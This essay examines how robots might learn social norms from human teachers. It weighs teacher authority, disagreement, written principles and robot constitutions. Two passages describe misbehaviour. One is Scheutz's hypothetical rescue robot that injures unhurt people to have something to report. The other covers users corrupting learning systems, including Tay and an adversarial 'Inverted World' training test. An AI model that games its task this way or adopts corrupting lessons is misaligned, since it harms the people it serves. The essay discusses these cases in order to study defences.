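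### Privacy

Many people who would gladly correct a robot might not want a stranger to watch them do it. 1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and lets owners mark rooms that the robot may not enter. SMARTmania points out that blurring a face does not hide the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table, and that a robot that never enters the bathroom can't clean it.

These protections also limit what a robot can learn about norms. Blurring could hide who is present, what their roles are, and whether somebody has just frowned. Bedrooms and bathrooms have some of the strictest norms in a home, and a robot that stays out of these rooms can't learn their norms there. It also has less need of them, but a robot that helps an elderly person get dressed would need to know them.

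Privacy gives owners another reason to teach local rules rather than general ones. A rule about the hall can stay on the family's own robot because it is no use to anyone else, but a lesson about couriers helps 10,000 households only if some record of it leaves the house. A robot that learns from spoken corrections could reduce this problem, because sending a sentence such as "point couriers to the right address" would reveal much less than sending the video. This would work only if the sentence alone was enough to teach other robots.

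The owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone the robot meets. She can decide when a remote operator can connect, but a visiting friend or a child may have no say. The problem is much greater in a hospital, where patients didn't choose the robot and may be too ill to object, and where the norms the robot most needs to learn concern undressing, pain and bad news. If the hospital's own nurses teach the robot, no outsider has to see these scenes, which is an advantage of local teachers over remote ones.

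### What teaching does to the teacher

People's willingness to teach could also change with experience. Scheutz discusses how teaching a machine might affect the teacher, but mostly raises questions rather than reporting results.

One of Scheutz's concerns is who gets blamed when a machine fails to learn from a lesson, since it may be unclear whether its learning algorithm was at fault or its teacher left something out. He expects people to blame the machine, at least at first, but thinks some teachers will blame themselves, especially if they cared about its success. A nurse may also have to explain herself to her manager if a robot upsets a patient by following a rule she taught it. It would be safer for her to say nothing, because nobody would hold her responsible for a rule she never mentioned.

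Scheutz also expects success to make teachers proud, and Chi and Malle provide some evidence for this. Their interactive teachers took more credit for the robot's improvement than the supervisors did, even though the researchers controlled its performance. Teachers might also blame themselves for failures they did not cause, but the experiment could not show this because the robot always ended up performing well.

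He worries that pride could grow into a one-sided emotional bond with the machine. The closest evidence from repeated teaching is mildly reassuring. Ayub and colleagues' participants rated their robots' warmth at 2.8 out of 7 on average, and the ratings did not change significantly between the first and last sessions. But the researchers had deliberately given the robot no social behaviour, and participants typed their lessons into a tablet. A robot that talks and thanks its teacher by name could have a very different effect.

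Frustration is a more immediate concern. Scheutz predicts that people will soon get annoyed with a robot that keeps asking them to rephrase their instructions, and that a robot's careless remarks can also put them off. For example, a robot that says "no problem" after a lesson may seem to belittle a skill that took its teacher years to learn. This complicates the advice that robots should ask when they are unsure, because every question uses up some of the teacher's patience.

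Human tutors often understand a subject better after explaining it, and Palo Alto University's *How Robot Errors Impact Children's Teaching and Learning* reports a similar benefit for children who taught a robot, but only if the robot made either no errors or typical ones. Adults on a ward would probably gain less because they already know its norms, although explaining a norm, such as leaving the lights off until seven, might help a nurse notice that staff no longer remember the reason for it.

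Scheutz's more distant worry is that machines will learn so fast that people feel inferior to them. He borrows the term "Promethean shame" from the philosopher Günther Anders for the inadequacy people feel when their own products surpass them. In one of his examples, a person starts explaining how to use a drill, and the robot interrupts to say that it has just learned everything it needs from other robots. Such an interruption would discourage most teachers, and if the lesson is about a norm, the robot could also be wrong that it has nothing left to learn. A nurse who starts explaining when to turn on the corridor lights may stop if the robot says it already knows, even though it may have learned the rule for a different ward.

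## Whether human teachers should be the main source of data about norms

Whether human teachers should be the "main source" of data about norms depends on whether that phrase refers to how much data they supply or how much it matters. A teacher can supply very little of a robot's data and still matter more than the rest of it. Suppose a nurse tells a hospital robot that the corridor lights come on at seven, although everything it has learned from other hospitals suggests six. Almost anyone would want the robot to take her word for it, even though her sentence is a tiny fraction of the data it has learned from.

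### Three meanings of "main source"

"Main source" could mean that teachers supply most of the data. For a robot with a language model, this is unrealistic. If a ward's staff gave it 50 corrections of 20 words every day for a year, they would produce 365,000 words, whereas developers train language models on trillions. Most of that text has nothing to do with norms, but teachers would probably also supply fewer of the norms themselves, since models already estimate common norms well and few people may volunteer to teach. This reading was more plausible when robots had few other sources. Scheutz's argument that no statistical process can extract an answer that is not in the data still holds, but the data now contain many more of the answers.

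"Main source" could also mean that the robot uses data from teachers to correct data from other sources. It would start with what it had learned from text and observation, and if a teacher contradicted this, it would normally follow the teacher. The argument for this reading is that teachers have local knowledge.

Or it could mean that teachers have the final authority on what the norm is. The nurse's word about the lights would then be decisive, rather than just good evidence, because there would be nothing further to check it against. This reading relies on the definition of a norm and on the need for accountability.

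People can have final authority over a robot's norms without teaching it much. For example, a hospital's staff could decide all of their robot's norms by voting every January, but they might never correct the robot between votes.

### The argument from definition

Malle and colleagues define a norm partly by what people demand of each other. A robot with a thermometer could discover that everyone on the ward is wrong about the temperature, but it could not discover that the staff have a norm of using surnames if none of them demands it. All evidence about the demand must therefore ultimately come from people.

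Malle and colleagues apply this to the robot as well. To represent a norm, the robot must know that people follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. To comply with the norm, it must follow the instruction for that reason. A robot that used surnames only because its manufacturer programmed it to would behave correctly, but on this account it would not be complying with the ward's norm.

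The argument implies that norms come from people, but not that people must teach them to robots. A hospital could send its staff an anonymous questionnaire about how to address patients before it had any plans to buy a robot. The robot could later read the results, or a memo from the head nurse, and learn from people who had not been trying to teach it.

A questionnaire has an advantage over a teacher. The definition requires that enough members of the community make the demand, but one nurse knows for certain only what she demands herself. She has to estimate what her colleagues demand, and she may be wrong. Fifty completed questionnaires would measure their demands more directly.

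Teachers have even less authority over the other half of the definition, whether people actually follow the norm. A nurse can be mistaken about how often her colleagues wash their hands. Malle and colleagues don't think a robot can usually estimate this by watching alone. They suggest that its designer provide a starting value, which the robot updates by watching people and asking them about their practices, as travellers do in a foreign country.

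The argument from definition thus implies that the community as a whole has final authority on what its norms are. What an individual teacher says is usually good evidence of those norms.

### Local knowledge and data collected in advance

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, a position paper by 19 researchers that grew out of three workshops, argues broadly for teachers as a source of corrections. Its premise is that neither programming nor pretraining will make a robot fully reliable among people, because the robot will meet situations nobody prepared it for and will always need some adjustment to its users' preferences, values and needs.

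The paper favours interactive learning over training on large datasets. In interactive learning, the teacher changes what the robot does, and the robot's behaviour changes what the teacher does next. The researchers expect robots to need fewer examples this way and to explore more safely, because a person can step in before something goes badly wrong.

Data collected before a robot arrives can't include people's reactions to that robot's mistakes. For example, a robot might wait politely outside a patient's room but block a wheelchair. Records of how nurses behave probably wouldn't help it avoid this mistake, because nurses would step aside. But the first person who needed to get past would tell it to move. According to the paper, even recordings of teaching sessions are of limited use for training, because this kind of learning depends on the interaction itself.

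The paper is about robot learning in general, however, and it argues for its claim without testing it. Part of the argument is about personal preferences, where the user is the obvious authority. The user of a robotic wheelchair can decide how fast it should take corners, but not, by herself, what other people in the corridor may expect of it. The paper's main claim could also be true even if pretraining supplied nearly all of a robot's norms.

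### Accountability

If a robot keeps waking patients at six, someone should be able to find out why and stop it. This is easier if the robot learned the time from a particular nurse than from millions of pages of text, because the hospital can ask the nurse what she meant. Scheutz also prefers explicit instruction to other kinds of learning for ensuring ethical behaviour, because a teacher can state the ethical principles that go with a task.

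Teaching can also make responsibility harder to assign. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* notes that traditional software has separate developers, testers and users, but these roles overlap when users teach a robot. The paper draws a comparison with compilers, programs that turn code into a form a computer can run. Few people would blame a compiler's developers for malicious code that someone else wrote, but people might blame them if errors in the compiler made good code malfunction. A robot could cause harm even if its engineer and its teacher each did their part correctly, if the engineer had assumed that people teach differently. If robots share lessons online, the person who taught a harmful norm may never have met the people it affects.

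A hospital could reduce these problems by recording who taught each norm and when. But it could also record which manager approved each written rule and when, so traceability alone is not a reason to prefer teachers.

Accountability can also mean that people who have to live with a robot should be able to challenge its behaviour. This is a better reason to let them correct it, whatever it first learned from. But it applies to patients and visitors as well as nurses, and they may want different things.

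### When teachers disagree

Suppose one nurse tells the robot to collect trays while patients are still in the dining area, and another tells it to wait until the patients have left. The robot should first check whether the nurses really disagree. One may have meant lunch, when the staff need the tables, and the other supper, when patients like to stay and talk. In that case both nurses are right, and the robot only needs to store the time of day as part of each norm's context.

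When a lesson contradicts what a robot has already learned, the teaching may be poor, or the robot's model of what the teacher wants may be imperfect. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* lists how a robot can tell the two apart as an open problem.

If the disagreement is real, the robot needs a way to pool what people tell it. The program that Olson and Forbus taught in ordinary sentences does this with Dempster's rule, a formula for combining evidence from several sources. As described earlier, each sentence gets a weight of 0.9, with 0.1 left uncommitted. If x teachers say that an action is forbidden and y say that it is optional, the combined weight for "forbidden" is

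(0.1^y − 0.1^(x+y)) / (0.1^x + 0.1^y − 0.1^(x+y))

The program's estimate is about 0.91 when three teachers say the action is forbidden and two disagree. It is also about 0.91 when 51 say so and 50 disagree, because opposing statements cancel out and only the majority's lead of one matters. The program accepts a norm when its estimate reaches 0.9, so it would treat the action as forbidden in both cases.

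This makes some sense if the teachers are reporting an independent fact, such as what a sign at the entrance said, but much less if they are reporting their own demands. When 101 people split almost evenly, the natural conclusion is that the community is divided and may have no norm on the matter. A robot that reported 91% confidence would hide that division from anyone who asked.

The robot could give some teachers more weight than others. If a senior nurse's "forbidden" has a weight of 0.9 and a trainee's "optional" has a weight of 0.5, the same rule gives about 0.82 to "forbidden" and 0.09 to "optional", and leaves 0.09 uncommitted. Olson and Forbus say it is important to distinguish reliable from unreliable sources, although their program gives every source the same weight. Someone would have to choose the weights, and could settle many disagreements in advance by doing so.

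Majority rule also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 12 nurses would mildly like the robot to tidy bedside tables (a deontic force of +0.1), while three patients consider it completely unacceptable for anyone to move their belongings (−1). A vote favours tidying by 12 to 3. The average force is

(12 × 0.1 − 3 × 1) / 15 = −0.12

which is a mild prohibition. This protects the three patients a little better, but it is not a view that any of the 15 people holds. Averages also reward exaggeration, since a nurse who really wanted tidy tables could claim a force of +1.

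The robot would do better to store who holds each view than to reduce the views to one number. It could then tidy only the tables of patients who don't object. That wouldn't work for the corridor lights, which are either on or off for everyone. Someone has to make a single decision about them, but a robot that stored both views could at least tell the head nurse that her staff disagree.

### When teachers corrupt the robot

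The best-known case of users corrupting a learning system is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Tay learned partly from its conversations, and users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Malle and colleagues mention Tay and accept that some people will try to corrupt a robot. They reply that children face the same problem, and that "we must trust human communities" to make up for bad teachers. They do not test this claim, but a calculation shows when it would hold. Suppose a robot asks several people about a norm and adopts the majority answer, and that each person is wrong with the same probability, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that the robot learns the wrong norm.

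| People asked | Each is wrong 20% of the time | Each is wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 68% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 85% |

The community makes up very well for bad teachers if they are a minority and act independently, but asking more people makes things worse if most of them make the same mistake. This could happen if most nurses wrongly believed that their colleagues still insisted on first names.

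The calculation also assumes that everyone has an equal say, but people who want to corrupt a robot may give it many more lessons than people who want to teach it well. If five people out of 100 each give it 40 bad lessons, and the other 95 each give it one good lesson, then 68% of its lessons are bad. Giving each person equal weight would reduce the bad share to 5%. A hospital can do this because it knows who its staff are, but it is much harder on a public website, where one person can open many accounts. The reply is therefore more convincing for a robot on a ward than for a chatbot like Tay.

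The comparison with children is only partly reassuring. When a child learns something bad from a neighbour, the damage is limited to one child, and years of other influences can undo it. A robot that shares its lessons could pass a bad one to thousands of others before anyone noticed. But its manufacturer could remove the lesson from all of them at once, which nobody can do with children.

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning* argues that robots need some "ground truth" about safety in addition to what the community teaches them, so that they can check where a lesson would lead and refuse to do anything dangerous. If the teacher made a mistake, the robot could explain the danger and help her teach better. Scheutz likewise warns that a machine that follows instructions blindly is likely to cause disaster. On both views, a teacher would not have the final say on everything.

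A robot that refuses a lesson or an order also has to decide what to say. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied orders that were both wrong and difficult for the robot. In nine versions of a scenario, someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw an empty cup, a cup of water or a cup of hot coffee onto a person. Participants chose the response they preferred, and the results suggest that a robot should consistently say that the action would be wrong, even when it could also say that it was physically unable to obey. A robot that mentioned only its weak arms might seem willing to throw the coffee if it had stronger ones. To give the better answer, a robot needs to know which norm the order would break, so a filter that only blocked the action would not be enough.

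### Owners and bystanders

A teacher can be honest and consistent and still teach a robot something that other people reject. Suppose an owner teaches the robot that collects her prescriptions to cut in front of anyone in line who is looking at their phone. The other customers would object, but they aren't teaching the robot.

The definition of a norm helps here because it ties each norm to a community. The people who queue at the pharmacy determine its norms, and the robot's owner is only one of them. She and her family have much more authority over where the robot leaves the laundry basket at home. A robot could identify whose norm is at stake before deciding whose lessons to follow. The same problem arises within a family. Scheutz notes that several members may want to teach a robot different things, and says there are currently no good answers about whose orders it should follow. Dividing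 authority by context would settle some of these cases. For example, a teenager could decide what the robot does in her room, but not how loudly it plays music in the kitchen at night.

Even if the robot recognises that the norm belongs to the other customers, it may have little chance to learn from them. They see it for a few minutes, and most would rather complain to the pharmacist than teach it. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* notes that researchers have not widely explored how robots should deal with people who aren't teaching them, because studies often take place in laboratories. It suggests that a robot could have one policy for its task and another for reacting to everyone else. That would keep the owner's lessons about errands from affecting how the robot treats strangers, but the second policy would still need a source of data. For common norms like queuing, pretraining is probably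 a better source than the owner, because it does not depend on what she stands to gain.

### When the norm itself is unjust

Suppose the nurses on a ward always answer calls from patients with drug addictions last, and expect their colleagues to do the same. This meets the definition of a norm. If every nurse taught it honestly, the robot would learn it correctly and then treat those patients badly.

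Asking more nurses would not help, because their agreement is evidence only that the norm exists, and what people demand can't settle whether the norm is right. Teachers can therefore be an authority on a ward's norms without being one on which of them a robot should follow.

A defender of teaching could reply that every alternative has the same problem, since texts contain prejudices and so may any principles that engineers write. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks another source would be free of bias, but it doesn't show that teachers should have the final say. Different sources may also have different prejudices. The patients on the ward would probably judge the norm differently from the nurses, and the hospital's rules against discrimination would probably conflict with it.

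Robots could also affect the norms that people teach them. Hanson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that robots can unintentionally weaken people's moral norms. If a hospital robot always went to the same patients last, new nurses might take this as normal and later teach it to the next robot. The hospital would then have less reason to treat the nurses' lessons as independent evidence about norms.

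### Combining given norms with learned ones

Malle and colleagues propose combining built-in norms with learned ones, rather than having robots learn everything from teachers. They consider this hybrid the safest and most effective approach for the foreseeable future.

One reason to build some norms into robots is that some dangers are so strange that no teacher would think to mention them. Scheutz imagines a search-and-rescue robot that has to report wounded people after a disaster. When it finds an unhurt person, it injures them so that it has something to report. He argues that such cases are hard to prevent without explicit constraints, and asks who would provide those constraints.

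The hybrid leaves open which built-in norms a teacher may change. Ward staff must be able to teach the robot to use surnames instead of first names, but they should not be able to teach it to neglect patients. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) proposed a way to draw this line by giving a program five fixed principles. Four prohibit harming others, restricting their freedom, treating them unfairly and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth requires helping them. The program can learn anything else from people, but it rejects any lesson that contradicts what it can derive from the principles. For instance, it can work out that kicking a dog harms the dog, so it will treat kicking dogs as forbidden however often people praise it.

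Researchers tested the program in an "Inverted World", where every lesson was the opposite of the usual norm. For example, its teachers told it that people ought to hit each other and that they ought to eat with their fingers. The program was supposed to reject immoral lessons, like the first, and accept those that only changed a convention, like the second. A second version of the program had no principles.

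| | Without principles | With principles |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected lessons that broke a moral prohibition | 0 of 27 | 27 of 27 |
| Rejected lessons that broke a moral duty to help | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Accepted different conventions | 75 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

The version without principles shows what happens when teachers have final authority and all of them are wrong. The version with principles could still learn almost every local convention. Its one mistake was to reject talking back to a teacher, which it linked to harm.

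The principles did not protect duties, because a requirement to help people doesn't require every way of helping them, whereas a ban on harming people forbids every way of harming them. The program therefore could not infer that it should help someone who was injured. Olson and Forbus suggest writing more specific duties, and a hospital could require its robot to report every call for help. Fixed principles are thus much better for stopping a robot from learning something terrible than for specifying what it should do.

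The test was also easier than real life in two respects. Where earlier studies disagreed about whether an act was immoral or merely unconventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their principles. And the false lessons were only about what people should do, while the program's background facts stayed true. Prejudices often include false beliefs, such as that certain patients exaggerate their pain. A robot with this belief might not recognise that ignoring those patients was harmful, and so would never apply the principle.

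For this method, researchers chose the principles and added missing concepts to the program's store of knowledge by hand, and teachers still had to supply the conventions.

### Written principles and robot constitutions

Developers of language models also use written principles, but they rely on a model to interpret them. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a principle, and revises it, and developers train the model on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits the principles better. These choices replace many of the human ratings that developers would otherwise use.

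This greatly reduces the need for human raters, but people still have to write the principles, and in the original version they also rated how helpful the answers were. The model's feedback also can't add local facts that neither the model nor the principles contain. For example, applying the principle "let patients rest" to thousands of invented scenes would not reveal that the lights on a particular ward come on at seven.

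Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the approach to robots in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). A robot constitution is a list of written rules that a model uses to judge a robot's possible actions. The researchers had models generate rules from real-world data and amend them to add exceptions and detail, rather than writing every rule themselves. They also built a test, the ASIMOV benchmark, from sources including images of real scenes and hospital injury reports. With a generated constitution, agreement with the desired judgments reached 84.3%, higher than with a constitution written by people or with none.

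This result shows that people don't have to write general safety rules themselves. But the rules came from records of what had happened to people, and the researchers still needed a standard of desirable behaviour to score them against. The benchmark also covers dangers that most communities would recognise, such as those behind the injury reports. It doesn't test whether a robot can learn from a constitution how staff on a particular ward address patients.

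The approaches therefore differ mostly in what they need from people and when.

| Approach | What people provide beforehand | What people still provide on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching alone | Nothing about norms | Every norm |
| Hybrid of given and learned norms | A set of norms for the robot's role | Local norms, corrections and answers to questions |
| Fixed moral principles with learned conventions | The principles and the facts needed to apply them | Conventions and specific duties |
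| Written principles with model feedback | The principles, some ratings and the training text | Local facts and norms |
| Generated robot constitution | Records of past harm and a standard for judging the rules | Local norms and approval of amendments |

A hospital could combine these approaches by giving its robot its own short constitution. When a nurse corrected the robot, a language model could draft an amendment, such as "leave the corridor lights off until seven", for the head nurse to approve. Patients could also object to amendments, and the ward could not amend some rules, such as the one against neglecting anyone. The nurse would supply the correction, but she would share authority over it with her colleagues, her patients and the people who wrote the fixed rules.
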